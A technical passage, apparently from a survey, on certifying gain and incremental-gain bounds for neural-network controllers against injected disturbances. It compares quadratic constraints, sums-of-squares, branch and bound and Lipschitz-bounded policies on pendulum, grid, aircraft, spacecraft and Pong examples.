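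They tested this on a recurrent network with two neurons. When the constraints used only the fact that each activation's slope lies between 0 and 1, the gain bound was 14.22. ReLU constraints within a single step reduced it to 4.017, and constraints reaching three steps back reduced it to 1.136. The computing time rose from about 0.4 to 1.3 seconds. The true gain is at least 1, because the network's output is the output of the first neuron, and a positive one-step pulse injected into that neuron comes out at full size. So the first bound was more than twelve times too large, and the last was at most 14% too large. A test on two neurons gives little reason to expect the same improvement in a large controller.

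Considering only part of the state space also tightens the constraints. If x stays between −1 and 1 in the example loop, tanh(x) lies between 0.76x and x, so the one-neuron policy lies between 3.52y and 4y. The command gain is then at most 1/2.52, or about 0.40, instead of 1. This bound holds only while x remains in the interval, which requires a limit on the injection. If |d| never exceeds 2.52, then at x = 1 the rate of change 1 − 3.52 + d cannot be positive, and by symmetry the state cannot leave at −1 either, so the interval is a certified region. For networks with several layers, *Imitation Learning with Safety and L2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control* uses interval arithmetic to find the range of each neuron's input, starting from a range of states and working forward one layer at a time.

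These constraints assume that zero input produces zero output, which may not hold for a network with biases. One then has to centre the constraints on the loop's equilibrium or use incremental constraints, which compare two trajectories.

### Bounding slopes during reinforcement learning

A certificate for one set of weights is of little use during training, when the weights change with every update. Jin and Lavaei avoided this problem in 2018, in an early statement of the gain guarantee for reinforcement learning. They limited the policy's partial derivatives, which measure how steeply each command rises or falls with each measurement. The same certificate covers every policy within these limits, regardless of its number of neurons, even if the policy changes over time.

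The method converts slope limits into quadratic constraints by changing the measurements from one set of values to another, one at a time. The total change in a command is then a sum of pieces, one for each measurement. Each piece lies between the lower and upper slope limits times the change in that measurement, so it satisfies a quadratic constraint of the kind above. For a given set of limits, the method solves the semidefinite program repeatedly, starting from a small γ and raising it until a solution exists.

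The resulting γ bounds the effect of the exploration noise e, and the proof holds equally if e is a signal that an attacker injects into the command. This adversarial reading is a reinterpretation, because the original experiments include no attacker. The theorem does not cover a signal added to the measurement.

The method also requires the plant to be stable before the learned policy acts on it. A conventional "nominal" controller stabilizes the plant, and the policy adds a correction to improve performance. In the example loop, a nominal command of −3x leaves x' = −2x + r(x), where r is the learned correction. If we know only a Lipschitz bound l, meaning that r changes by at most l per unit change in x, we can certify stability for l below 2. If we also know that the slope of r lies between −l and 0.1l, we can certify stability for any l below 20, because only a positive slope counteracts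 the nominal controller.

Jin and Lavaei used this kind of information on two simulated systems. One was a formation of four aircraft, with 15 states in total, in which each aircraft sees only its distance from its neighbours. The other was a standard 39-bus model of the New England power grid, in which controllers adjust the generators' mechanical power to hold the frequency steady. The table gives the largest Lipschitz bound they could certify for the policies.

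| Information the constraint uses | Four aircraft | 39-bus grid |
|---|---|---|
| One Lipschitz bound for the whole policy | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Also which measurements each controller receives | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Also the sign of the slopes | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The last row is weaker evidence than the other two. Jin and Lavaei inferred the signs from the slopes they observed during training, and allowed a small margin for slopes of the opposite sign. Slopes observed in training prove nothing about the policy's response to measurements it has never received, which an attacker can supply. To use the last row, a defender would have to prove that the slope limits hold for every input. The Lipschitz bounds in the first two rows are easier to guarantee, since Jin and Lavaei could enforce them by scaling down the weight matrices whenever the bound was exceeded.

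Both certificates also depend on the state staying within a range. The aircraft's angles must stay within 90 degrees of zero, and the phase differences in the grid within 60 degrees. The theorem does not rule out an injection that pushes the system out of these ranges.

The learned policies performed well within the limits. In typical test runs they had a cost of 41.0 on the flight task, against 58.3 for the nominal controller, and 23.9 on the grid, against 50.8. Jin and Lavaei also trained grid policies without regulating their slopes. These did slightly better than the regulated policies at first, but began to get worse after about 500 iterations, until they had lost all their improvement and were destabilising the grid. Their Lipschitz constants grew throughout. This is one experiment on one task, but it suggests that slope limits can help the learning itself, apart from any certificate.

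Jin and Lavaei proved that the semidefinite program adds no looseness for linear plants, in that it has a solution whenever the loop remains stable with all the pieces varying independently within their slope limits. The looseness comes from allowing the pieces to vary independently, when in a real policy they all come from the same function.

In *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, Zenati and Aouf (2026) also work with the network's derivatives, but they start from a controller that is already trained and should not be altered. They compare the loop with a trusted reference loop and bound the energy and peak of the difference between their outputs. Their examples are a robot arm and a lander descending through an atmosphere. For a defender, this would divide the problem into an ordinary gain bound for the reference loop and a bound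 on how far the network can depart from it.

### Keeping the exact network

Two other approaches describe the network exactly. The first uses sums of squares. A polynomial that is a sum of squares, such as x² − 2xd + d² = (x − d)², cannot be negative, and such a decomposition can again be found by semidefinite programming. Korda describes each ReLU, with input z and output w, by the three conditions w ≥ z, w ≥ 0 and w(w − z) = 0, and searches for a polynomial V that satisfies the dissipation inequality wherever these conditions hold. V may depend on the neurons' outputs as well as on the state. Viewed as a function of the state alone, V can therefore have a different formula in each region where the network is linear, unlike a single quadratic xᵀPx.

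This method requires the plant's equations to be polynomial, and it excludes tanh because no finite set of polynomial conditions describes it. Allowing polynomials of higher degree makes the search more likely to succeed, but the matrices grow quickly. With 200 variables, counting states and neurons, there are 201 monomials of degree up to one and 20,301 of degree up to two.

Korda tested stability, not L2 gain, on random linear plants with ReLU controllers, using polynomials of degree at most two. The program certified every stable loop he generated. This result is surprisingly good because he also proved that no algorithm can decide stability for all such loops, and he suggests that worst-case analysis may be the wrong way to judge the problem. Random plants may also be easier to certify than the ones engineers care about. His certificates are valid only up to the solver's floating-point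 error.

The second approach, branch and bound, does not require V to have a convenient form. Someone proposes a V, which may be another neural network, and the verifier checks the dissipation inequality over a box of states and injections by computing a guaranteed lower bound on the quantity that must be positive. If the bound is positive, the inequality holds throughout the box. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box and repeats the check on each part.

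For the one-neuron network with V = x² and γ = 1, the quantity to check is

d² − x² − V' = d² + x² + 4x tanh(x) − 2xd

Suppose x and d both lie between 0.5 and 1. Taking the smallest value of each positive term and the largest value of 2xd gives the lower bound 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.92 − 2 = −0.58, which is too low to prove the inequality. If we cut the square into four equal squares and repeat the calculation, the lowest of the four bounds is 0.24, so the inequality holds on the whole square. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which many of the recent studies use, works on the same principle but computes tighter bounds and processes many boxes in parallel on graphics processors.

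Given enough time, splitting removes most of the looseness, but it limits the certificate to a bounded set of states and injections.

### A certified pendulum

Junnarkar and colleagues compared quadratic constraints with branch and bound on the same controller. Their plant is an inverted pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg on a 0.5 m arm. A motor at the pivot can apply at most 0.75 Nm, barely enough to hold the arm horizontal, and the injection can add up to 0.075 Nm to the motor's torque. The controller is a recurrent network with eight ReLU neurons and two internal states, so the loop has four states. The certificate applies to a model discretised in steps of 0.01 seconds.

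The certificate has two conditions on the region where V(x) ≤ ρ. First, the region must be invariant, meaning that no permitted injection can move the loop out of it in one step, so a loop that starts inside never leaves. Second, the dissipation inequality must hold with γ = 100 everywhere in the region. The output z consists of the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. For a given V, the aim is to make ρ, and therefore the certified region, as large as possible.

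They did this in four ways. The first two use the same quadratic V and the same controller, which came from an earlier design method based on matrix inequalities. These two differ only in that the first describes the sine function, the torque limit and the neurons by quadratic constraints, while the second analyses them directly with α,β-CROWN. The third trains a new V, and the fourth trains the controller as well. The trained V is a quadratic function multiplied by a correction from a neural network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, so the certificate is far larger than the controller.

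| Method | Certified area (rad · rad/s) | Total time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic constraints | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and V | 8.2 | 9 |
| α,β-CROWN, trained V | 10.8 | 36 |
| α,β-CROWN, trained V and controller | 12.5 | 32 |

Training searches for the states and injections that violate the conditions most, and adjusts V and the controller to remove the violations. Once several rounds have found no violations, it enlarges the box of states and continues. Training took 6 minutes in the last case, and verification took the other 26.

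Replacing the quadratic constraints multiplied the certified area by 51, and the training that followed increased it by only about 50%. Most of the area that the first method failed to certify was therefore already safe before that training. But quadratic constraints are probably not as weak in general as the factor of 51 suggests, because Junnarkar and colleagues kept V fixed while they searched over different local constraints for the sine and the torque limit. That V came from a design that ignored the torque limit, and a new quadratic V might have certified a larger area.

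A better verifier seems unlikely to enlarge the certified region by much. For the final controller and V, the certified region has an area of 12.5, and a search for counterexamples found none in a region of area 13.1.

The gain bound of γ = 100 allows an injection that stays at its limit of 0.075 Nm to produce a long-run root-mean-square output as large as 100 × 0.075 = 7.5, which would be more than a full turn if it were all angle. The same pendulum hanging straight down with no controller has a gain of only about 10 for small torques. At its natural frequency of 4.4 radians per second, gravity and inertia cancel, and only the damping of 0.1 Nm per rad/s limits the velocity. The certified gain of the controlled pendulum is therefore about ten times as large, although the comparison is between different resting positions.

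The invariance condition restricts the state more than the gain bound does. A disc of radius 7.5 has an area of about 177, 14 times that of the largest certified region. The region could reach 7.5 only if it were very narrow; an ellipse of area 12.5 that did so would extend just 0.53 in the other direction. Invariance also limits the state at every moment, whereas the gain bound limits an average.

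The comparison changes for weaker injections, because the gain bound shrinks in proportion to the injection and the certified region does not. A disc with the same area as the region has a radius of 2, and the gain bound falls below this when the injection is under 0.02 Nm, about a quarter of its limit. The verification leaves out a small ball, with a radius of about 0.03, around the point where the state and the injection are both zero, because the dissipation inequality becomes an equality there and α,β-CROWN proves only strict inequalities. Bounding the gain for very small signals would need a separate argument, such as a linear analysis near the resting point.

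The loop's true gain may be far below 100. Junnarkar and colleagues fixed γ in advance and maximised the area, so their results do not show how small γ could have been.

A second experiment replaced the independent injection with one that depends on the command. At each instant, the injection can take any value up to a quarter of the controller's requested torque after the torque limit is applied. It was meant to represent errors in the model, but it also describes an attacker who can alter each command by up to 25%. The certificate in this experiment covers only stability. The certified area was 0.80 with quadratic constraints. With α,β-CROWN, it was 6.0 before training, 7.1 with a trained V, and 8.1 when the controller was trained too. The last result took 115 minutes.

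### How large a loop can be certified

The pendulum's controller has eight neurons, while a typical learned policy has hundreds or thousands. Larger systems have been certified, but usually with weaker guarantees or a coarser approximation of the network. No single number captures the scale of these systems, because a method may work for a large network controlling a small plant, or the reverse.

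| Source | What it certifies | Plant | Network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Lavaei | Gain, by slope limits | Four aircraft, 15 states | Any size within the limits | – |
| Korda | Stability | Linear, 10 states | 500 neurons, one layer | 59 s |
| Korda | Stability | Linear, 10 states | 600 neurons, 30 layers | 16 s |
| Korda | Stability | Linear, 50 states | 10 neurons | 46 s |
| Junnarkar and colleagues | Gain and invariance | Pendulum, 2 states | 8 neurons, 2 internal states | 32 min |

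Korda's times cover only the solver, running on a laptop. His software took more than two hours to set up the problem with 20 states and 500 neurons.

The number of neurons is the main obstacle for semidefinite programs. The matrix has a row for every state, neuron and injection, and the tighter constraints add unknowns for every pair of neurons. Even when they don't look back in time, the ReLU constraints of Vahedi Noori and colleagues have about 2q² unknown weights for q neurons. Their two-neuron example has 10 weights, and a network of 1,000 neurons would have about two million.

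A small-gain test avoids this growth by reducing the network to a single Lipschitz bound, but this discards information about how the network and the plant interact. In *Learning Integral Quadratic Constraints with Applications to Observer Design*, Virdis, Dörfler and colleagues (2026) found that certificates using only a Lipschitz bound are typically much more conservative than those using general quadratic constraints. The difference is largest when the plant responds very differently in different directions. They studied state estimation, but the inequalities are the same.

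*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) splits the large matrix inequality into parts and handles the earlier layers with fast methods for estimating Lipschitz bounds. The size of the remaining optimization problem depends on the widths of the last two layers, not on the network's depth. The method keeps some of the interaction between plant and network and includes the small-gain test as a special case. It certifies the incremental gain, and the paper reports the best bounds so far for large networks.

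With branch and bound, the number of states is a more serious problem. Halving every side of an n-dimensional box produces 2ⁿ smaller boxes. The pendulum's four states and one injection give 32 boxes, and 50 states would give about 10¹⁵. Real verifiers choose their splits more carefully, but *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) still reports that the required computation grows rapidly with the number of states. Its method runs on graphics processors and succeeds on six different systems, but the paper describes plants of very high dimension, such as large networks of connected systems, as an open problem.

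The annual competition for neural-network verifiers gives an idea of what counts as a hard problem at the end of 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark on the stability of a neural controller for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The verifiers must check randomly chosen rings between two levels of V. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, replaced the quadrotor's physics with a shallow ReLU network trained to imitate it, so that ReLU is the only nonlinearity. A proof therefore applies to the imitation, and the difference between it and the real aircraft would have to be covered separately, for instance as an injection. The benchmark itself includes no injection or gain bound.

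In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) present a faster branch-and-bound method that follows the loop over several time steps. But they call scale "the central obstacle" and write that the best current solvers cannot yet handle the networks and nonlinear plants of real autonomous systems. To get a gain bound for a controller of that size today, a designer has to either use slope or Lipschitz limits, which give a looser bound, or choose a controller structure that guarantees the bound before training begins.

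## Small input changes and the incremental gain

The gain bounds of 1 and 2 for the example loop depend on only one property of the policy, that π(y) lies between 2y and 4y. A policy with π(y) = 2y for y below 1 and π(y) = 4y from there on has this property, even though its output jumps from 2 to 4 at y = 1. Both bounds still hold, because their proofs use the property at each measurement separately. But if the true measurement is just below 1, a sensor injection of 0.001, or even a billionth, doubles the correction.

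Machine learning researchers call such an input, changed by a tiny amount to alter a network's output sharply, an adversarial example. A finite L2 gain does not exclude them. The output of a network with continuous activations cannot jump, but it can change very steeply. Two ReLU neurons in parallel with a linear connection can replace the jump with a ramp from 2 at y = 1 to 4.004 at y = 1.001, which has a slope of about 2,000.

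The jump can also make the command switch repeatedly without an attacker. Suppose the loop carries a constant load d between 1 and 3. Below x = 1, x' = d − x is positive, and from 1 upwards, x' = d − 3x is negative, so the state stays at 1 while the command switches between −2 and −4. The average command must be −(1 + d) to balance the load, so the command is −4 for a fraction (d − 1)/2 of the time. With d = 2 and a controller that acts every 0.01 time units, the command changes by about 2 at every step.

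Throughout this, x is only half of d, well within the gain bound of 1. The actuator takes the wear, and the output x does not show it. Adding the command to the output would not help, since |u| never exceeds 4|x| and so has a finite gain too. (Strictly, no single value of the policy at x = 1 balances the load. The usual remedy allows any command between −2 and −4 there, and the gain proofs cover all of them.)

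### Comparing two responses

To exclude this behaviour, a guarantee has to compare two runs of the same loop. Let the injections d and d̃ produce the outputs z and z̃. The incremental gain is the smallest γ for which

∫₀ᵀ |z − z̃|² dt ≤ γ² ∫₀ᵀ |d − d̃|² dt + β(x(0), x̃(0))

holds for every pair of injections, every pair of initial states and every T. The allowance β is zero when both runs start from the same state. *Linear Parameter-Varying Control of Nonlinear Systems based on Incremental Stability* (2019) traces the idea to Zames's 1966 paper. If a loop at rest stays at rest without an injection, setting d̃ = 0 gives back the ordinary gain inequality from rest, so the ordinary gain is never larger than the incremental one. For linear loops the two are equal, because the difference between two responses is itself a response.

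Contraction is a related property that compares runs with the same input but different starting points. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls a system contracting if the distance between any two such runs after t steps is at most βαᵗ times their initial distance, with α below 1. The effect of the starting point then decays exponentially.

Both properties are easy to check in the example loop if the slope of π, and not only the ratio π(y)/y, lies between 2 and 4. The difference Δ between two runs then obeys

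Δ' = Δ − k(Δ + Δv) + Δd

for some k between 2 and 4, where Δv and Δd are the differences between the injections. This is the equation of the loop itself, so the earlier calculations apply unchanged. The incremental gains are at most 1 from the command and 2 from the sensor, and two runs with the same input approach each other at least as fast as e^(−t). The one-neuron network π(y) = 2y + 2 tanh(y) meets this stronger condition.

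For the policy with the jump, the incremental gain from d to x is still 1, because the command-channel calculation relies only on the policy's output never rising more slowly than 2y. The incremental gain from the sensor, however, is infinite. Suppose two runs start from rest, with sensor injections that hold the measurement at exactly 1 in one run and just below 1 in the other for a short time τ. The commands are −4 and −2, so the states move apart at a rate of about 2. The two injections have to differ by the same amount as the states, about 2t at time t, so the energy of their difference is about 4τ³/3. When both injections stop, the states are about 2τ apart, and this gap decays as e^(−t), which gives the output difference an energy of about 2τ². The ratio of the energies is about 3/(2τ), which grows without limit as τ shrinks. At τ = 0.01 it is 150, whereas the ordinary sensor gain allows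 an energy ratio of at most 4.

### Loads and moving targets

An attacker's signal usually adds to loads already acting on the plant, and the ordinary gain is a weak guarantee in that case. Suppose a load of 2.5 acts for 100 time units, so its norm is 25, and an attacker adds a signal of norm 0.01. With a gain of 1, the norm of x is at most 25 without the attack and 25.01 with it. These bounds allow the attack to change x by as much as 50. An incremental gain of 1 would limit the change to 0.01.

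Even when the closed loop has finite L2 gain, a small input change can have a large effect. Let π(y) be 4y up to y = 1, 4 from there to y = 2, and 2y beyond that. This policy is continuous, its slope never exceeds 4, and it always lies between 2y and 4y. Under a load of 2.5, a state below 1 settles at 0.83 and a state above 2 settles at 2.5. In between, x' = x − 1.5, so the state moves away from 1.5. If the state is close enough to 1.5, an arbitrarily small nudge can determine which of the two resting points it reaches, and the difference lasts as long as the load does.

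The same problem arises when the state should track a target r instead of zero. The correction for a tracking error e is then π(r + e) − π(r). The condition that π(y) lies between 2y and 4y guarantees that this correction lies between 2e and 4e only at r = 0. Around r = 1.5, the policy with the flat section applies no correction to small errors. An incremental condition bounds the change in π between every pair of points, so it covers every target.

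In *Nonlinear Tracking and Rejection using Linear Parameter-Varying Control*, Koelewijn, Tóth and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the effect with conventional controllers, not neural networks. They simulated a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches, with a target position that stepped from 0 to 0.5 m. They designed one controller for the ordinary gain, with a bound of 0.94, and another for the incremental gain, with a bound of 1.2. Without a load, both tracked the step well. Under a constant force of 16 N, about 18 times the spring's force at the target, the first controller oscillated despite its smaller bound, while the second still tracked smoothly.

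The comparison is slightly confounded because the incremental controller also had an estimator for the constant load. A hardware test on a motor-driven disk with an off-centre weight gave a similar result. The two bounds were 1.1 and 1.2, and the ordinary design again did much worse under a constant load.

### The policy's Lipschitz bound and the loop's incremental gain

Much of the work on robust learned controllers limits only the policy's sensitivity, through its Lipschitz bound L. *STA* (2026), which studies attacks that delay one sensor of a driving policy, bounds the error in the command by L times the difference between the delayed and current readings. But the altered command then moves the plant, which changes the next measurement, and whether the difference grows from there also depends on the plant.

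In the example loop, a Lipschitz bound on the policy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finite incremental gain. The policy with the flat section has a Lipschitz bound of 4, but its loop has no finite incremental gain. With the jump policy, which has no Lipschitz bound, the incremental gain from command to state is 1. The policy π(y) = 0 has a Lipschitz bound of zero, and every deviation in its loop grows as e^t. A linear policy of slope k has an incremental command gain of 1/(k − 1), so the loop becomes more sensitive as k decreases toward 1, and at k = 1 it is no longer stable.

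An unstable plant is not the only cause. Barbara, Wang and colleagues give an example in which the plant is contracting by itself:

x(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| + u(t) + w(t)

A copy of this model runs alongside the plant and predicts its state without knowing the disturbance w. The policy acts on the gap e between the measured and predicted states, with u = min(2.5 − 5e, 0), so its Lipschitz bound is 5. Runs with different starting states converge when w is zero, but may not when w is constantly 2. If the plant starts at 0 and the model at −1, the state settles at −1.44. If the plant starts at −1 and the model at 0, the state cycles forever through roughly 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3. The gain is still finite, so the state stays bounded, but its long-run behavior now depends on where the plant and model start. The example shows a limit of the structure behind their Youla-REN controllers.

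A policy's Lipschitz bound can certify the loop when combined with a bound on the rest of the loop. The incremental small-gain theorem requires the product of the policy's Lipschitz bound and the plant's incremental gain to be below 1. Moving 3y of the policy into the example plant, as before, gives a plant gain of 1/2. What remains of the one-neuron policy has a Lipschitz bound of 1, so the product is 1/2 and the theorem applies. What remains of the policy with the flat section has a bound of 3, so the product is 1.5 and the theorem does not apply. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) likewise certifies a limit on how much reward an attacker can take from a Lipschitz policy, but only if the environment's transitions and rewards are Lipschitz too. This assumption is demanding for a walking robot, because the forces change abruptly whenever a foot lands.

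Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with three algorithms on seven simulated tasks and estimated the maximal Lyapunov exponent of the whole loop, which is the average rate at which two nearby trajectories separate. The exponent was zero in every task without control, but positive in all the walking and running tasks with trained policies. Changing a simulated walker's torso angle by 0.0005 degrees clearly changed its motion after 50 steps. Such a loop has no finite incremental gain from any input that can change the state, because even an arbitrarily small pulse produces a lasting difference.

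Part of the cause is the humanoid's walking reward, which depends only on the torso's height, angle and speed, so nothing in training discourages trajectories from drifting apart in the rest of the state. Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, therefore fine-tune a trained policy with a new reward for following its own best recorded trajectory in every observed dimension. For policies trained with SAC, this cut the exponent by a factor of 8 to 56. On humanoid walking it fell from 0.192 to 0.0034. If these are rates per step, a difference that used to grow ten-thousandfold in 48 steps now takes about 2,700, longer than the 1,000-step test episodes. For a second algorithm, PPO, the exponent fell by a factor of about three at best and rose slightly on one task, so the paper's claim of a tenfold reduction holds only for SAC. All the exponents remained positive, so trajectories still separate.

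### Attacks on Lipschitz-bounded policies

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, tested whether a Lipschitz bound on the policy helps against actual attacks. Their first task was to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there with limited torque. The best policy reverses the torque abruptly at certain boundaries, much like the policy with the jump. An ordinary network learned these sharp boundaries and reached an average reward of −153. A network with a Lipschitz bound of 4 learned smoother ones and reached −157, almost as good.

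The attacker could change the measured state by up to 0.11 at each step, and computed the changes by gradient descent through a simulation of the entire loop. Under this attack the ordinary policy could not keep the pendulum upright, while the bounded policy kept it upright with only a slight wobble. Delaying the measurements by 0.1 seconds gave the same result. Robustness rose steadily as the bound fell, up to a point. At a bound of 3 the policy performed worse even without an attack, probably because no policy that smooth can do the task well.

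The second task was the video game Pong, which the policy plays from greyscale images and wins by at most 21 points. The researchers compared random noise with two attacks computed from the network itself. Both repeatedly adjust the image in the direction that changes the network's output most. One limits the L2 norm of the whole change, and the other limits the change to each pixel. The table gives the average size at which each kind of disturbance made the policy lose.

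| Network | Proved bound | Largest sensitivity found | Score without attack | Random noise | Whole-image attack | Per-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | – | 738 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalisation | 20 | 6.05 | −18.7 | – | – | – |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 4.16 | 17.5 | 33.4 | 183 | 2.01 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 | 2.08 |
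| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 | 0.63 |

With a bound of 10, the best network scored about half a point lower and withstood whole-image attacks more than ten times as large. But the results depended heavily on the method used to enforce the bound. Spectral normalisation, the usual method, never produced a winning policy at bounds of 20 or less. It divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest amplification, so that no layer amplifies its input by a factor of more than 1.

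Multiplying the layers' largest amplifications overestimates the sensitivity of the whole network. For example, the two weight matrices of the previous section's policy, 3 ReLU(y) − 3 ReLU(−y), have norms √2 and 3√2, whose product is 6, but the function is 3y and its true Lipschitz constant is 3. In the Pong network with a proved bound of 20, the largest sensitivity found was about 6, so training had far less freedom than the bound suggests. Sandwich layers use the quadratic constraints of the activations to bound layers in combination, which lets a single layer amplify by more than 1. Tighter bounds don't fully explain the Sandwich network's advantage, because at a proved bound of 100 the two methods produced networks of almost equal measured sensitivity, but the Sandwich network scored higher and a whole-image attack had to be twice as large to beat it.

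These attack sizes probably make the defence look stronger than it is. Pong offers no gradient of the score, so the attacks maximised the change in the network's output at each frame rather than the harm to the score. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested much more thoroughly, using 2,328 attackers for each training method and each simulated robot. Most of these attackers had learned through reinforcement learning which perturbations do the most harm over time.

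Barbara, Wang and Manchester left open whether the benefits would carry over to real robots. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025) partly answered this in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, using a 1.8 m, 100 kg humanoid. An unconstrained policy made the robot vibrate because it had learned in simulation to rely on torque changes faster than real motors can follow. Spectral normalisation removed the vibration about as well as a penalty on the policy's gradients did, and used much less memory during training. This does not contradict the Pong result. The humanoid's policy receives 49 measurements instead of images, so the numerical bounds are not comparable, and the researchers could tune the overall bound with a factor on the last layer. They also tested for vibration, not attacks. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids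 via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), such bounds have so far been used on humanoids mainly to reduce oscillation.

Other recent work tries to avoid the drawbacks of a single bound for all inputs. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) notes that one constant cannot suit every region of the input space and can rule out the best policy, as happened with the pendulum. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) describes a local alternative that penalises the policy's sensitivity around the states it visits in training. This leaves the policy free to react sharply where the task requires it, but the penalty does not prove a bound on the policy's sensitivity, least of all away from those states.

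### Certifying the incremental gain of large networks

None of these experiments bounds the incremental gain of the loop. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published a method that does so for networks far larger than the earlier semidefinite programs could handle. They chose the incremental gain partly because the network's biases cancel in the difference between two runs. If the slope of an activation lies between 0 and 1, the differences δz in its input and δw in its output satisfy δw(δz − δw) ≥ 0. This is the usual quadratic constraint with differences in place of values.

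The new method avoids a full semidefinite program over every neuron by splitting the matrix inequality into a plant part and a network part, which share three unknown matrices. The first weights the network's input, the second its output, and the third the products of inputs and outputs. The small-gain test is the special case in which the first two are multiples of the identity and the third is zero. Because products have signs, the third matrix can encode that the network's output opposes the state, which a Lipschitz bound cannot do.

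The computation alternates between the two parts:

1. With the input weights fixed, a fast Lipschitz estimator works through all layers except the last.
2. A small semidefinite program then finds the remaining weights, together with a storage function for the difference between two runs.
3. With the network's part fixed, a second small program improves the input weights, and the next round begins.

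The search runs for up to ten rounds for each candidate gain. If it finds no certificate, that gain may still be valid, because the search does not try every possibility.

They tested the method on two linear plants, one with a single state and one with five, each containing an uncertain component. The networks had 50 neurons per layer and up to 5,000 layers, or 250,000 neurons. The table shows the best incremental gain bound from each approach. A dash means the program ran out of memory on a laptop with 16 GB.

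| Plant | Layers | Full program | New method | Small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 state | 20 | 6.48 | 6.51 | 7.40 |
| 1 state | 100 | – | 6.49 | 7.35 |
| 1 state | 5,000 | – | 6.92 | 7.61 |
| 5 states | 20 | 7.76 | 7.91 | 9.82 |
| 5 states | 100 | – | 7.98 | 9.72 |
| 5 states | 5,000 | – | 7.72 | 10.29 |

Where the full program still runs, the new bound is within about 3% of the full program's bound. It improves on the small-gain bound more for the plant with five states, perhaps because more states give the plant and the network more ways to interact. The bounds hardly change with network depth, which suggests that sensitivity does not grow from layer to layer in these test networks, although it can in networks trained without a constraint.

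In a third test, closer to a real controller, a 12 kg spacecraft docks with another under a conventional linear controller, and a trained network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons adds a correction. Each thruster's strength may be wrong by up to 5%, and the injection is an extra thrust. The full program bounds the incremental gain from this thrust to the relative position and velocity at 1.15, the new method at 1.23 and small gain at 1.79. The new method's bound means that if an attacker alters the thrust by a signal of norm 0.1, the trajectory changes by at most 0.123 in norm, whatever the other thrust disturbances. The same method can cover sensor attacks, because the equations also allow the injected signal to enter the network's input, but this test did not include one.

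A certified loop may never come to rest. Wang and colleagues give the example x(t+1) = (0.5 + b(t))x(t) + 1, where b(t) alternates between 0.1 and 0.2 and the constant 1 could be any nonzero number. With the constant at 1, all runs converge to the same endless alternation between 2.76 and 2.93. If one run of a certified loop settles at a fixed point, all of them do. The theory also requires the plant to be linear apart from components that satisfy incremental quadratic constraints. It does not yet come close to covering a walking robot, whose contacts with the ground produce the sensitivity that Young and Pugeault measured.

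## Training controllers that meet a gain bound

Any update during training can break the gain bound, so a designer who certifies only the finished controller may have to discard it and start again. It is safer to enforce the bound throughout training.

### Correcting each command

Donti and colleagues correct the network's commands rather than its weights. Before training, they design a linear controller and a quadratic storage function V that certifies it. At each moment, the network outputs a command, and a final layer replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies the certificate's inequality at the current state, even under the worst injection. Such a command always exists because the linear controller's command satisfies the inequality.

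In the example loop, take V = x², γ = 1 and x as the output. The worst injection at state x is d = x, which reduces the dissipation inequality to

xu ≤ −2x²

When x is positive, the command must be −2x or lower. If the network proposes −3x, the layer leaves it unchanged, and if the network proposes −0.5x, the layer changes it to −2x. For positive x, the corrected command is û − ReLU(û + 2x), where û is the network's proposal, so the correction adds one neuron. Gradients pass through the layer, so standard learning algorithms can train the network with it attached, and the gain bound holds from the first training episode.

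The guarantee covers injections into the plant but not into the sensor. Consider a policy with slope 2 for positive measurements and slope 1,000 for negative ones. The layer never alters this policy, and the policy's command gain is 1. But if an attacker sets v = −2x while x is positive, the policy receives −x and outputs the command +1000x, so x' = 1001x. The attacker can drive the state from almost zero to any positive value X with an injection of energy 2X²/1001. When the injection stops, x decays as e^(−t) and produces output energy X²/2, about 250 times the injection's energy. The sensor gain is therefore at least 15.8, and a steeper slope for negative measurements would make it larger.

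Counting the command as part of the output removes this weakness in the example loop. With |z|² = x² + u², γ = 2 and V = 4x², the layer allows only commands between −2.27x and −5.73x. Any policy in that range has a sensor gain to x of at most 2, by the earlier calculation for slopes between 2 and 6. Choosing V = 3.1x² instead certifies the same γ but allows only commands between about −3.0x and −3.2x, which leaves the network almost nothing to learn.

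Donti and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems. The table gives average costs over 50 runs, first in normal operation and then under a disturbance designed to raise the cost. They trained the networks in the table with PPO or, in the adversarial column, with an algorithm that trains the controller alongside an opponent.

| System | Robust linear controller | Plain network | Adversarially trained network | Projected network |
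|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 5 states | 253 / 1,009 | 21 / unstable | 27 / unstable | 33 / 2,321 |
| Cart with pole | 10.2 / 42.2 | 7.2 / 172.1 | 8.3 / 41.2 | 8.4 / 16.3 |
| Planar quadrotor | 13.8 / 64.8 | 7.7 / 137.6 | 12.2 / 63.1 | 8.3 / 26.5 |
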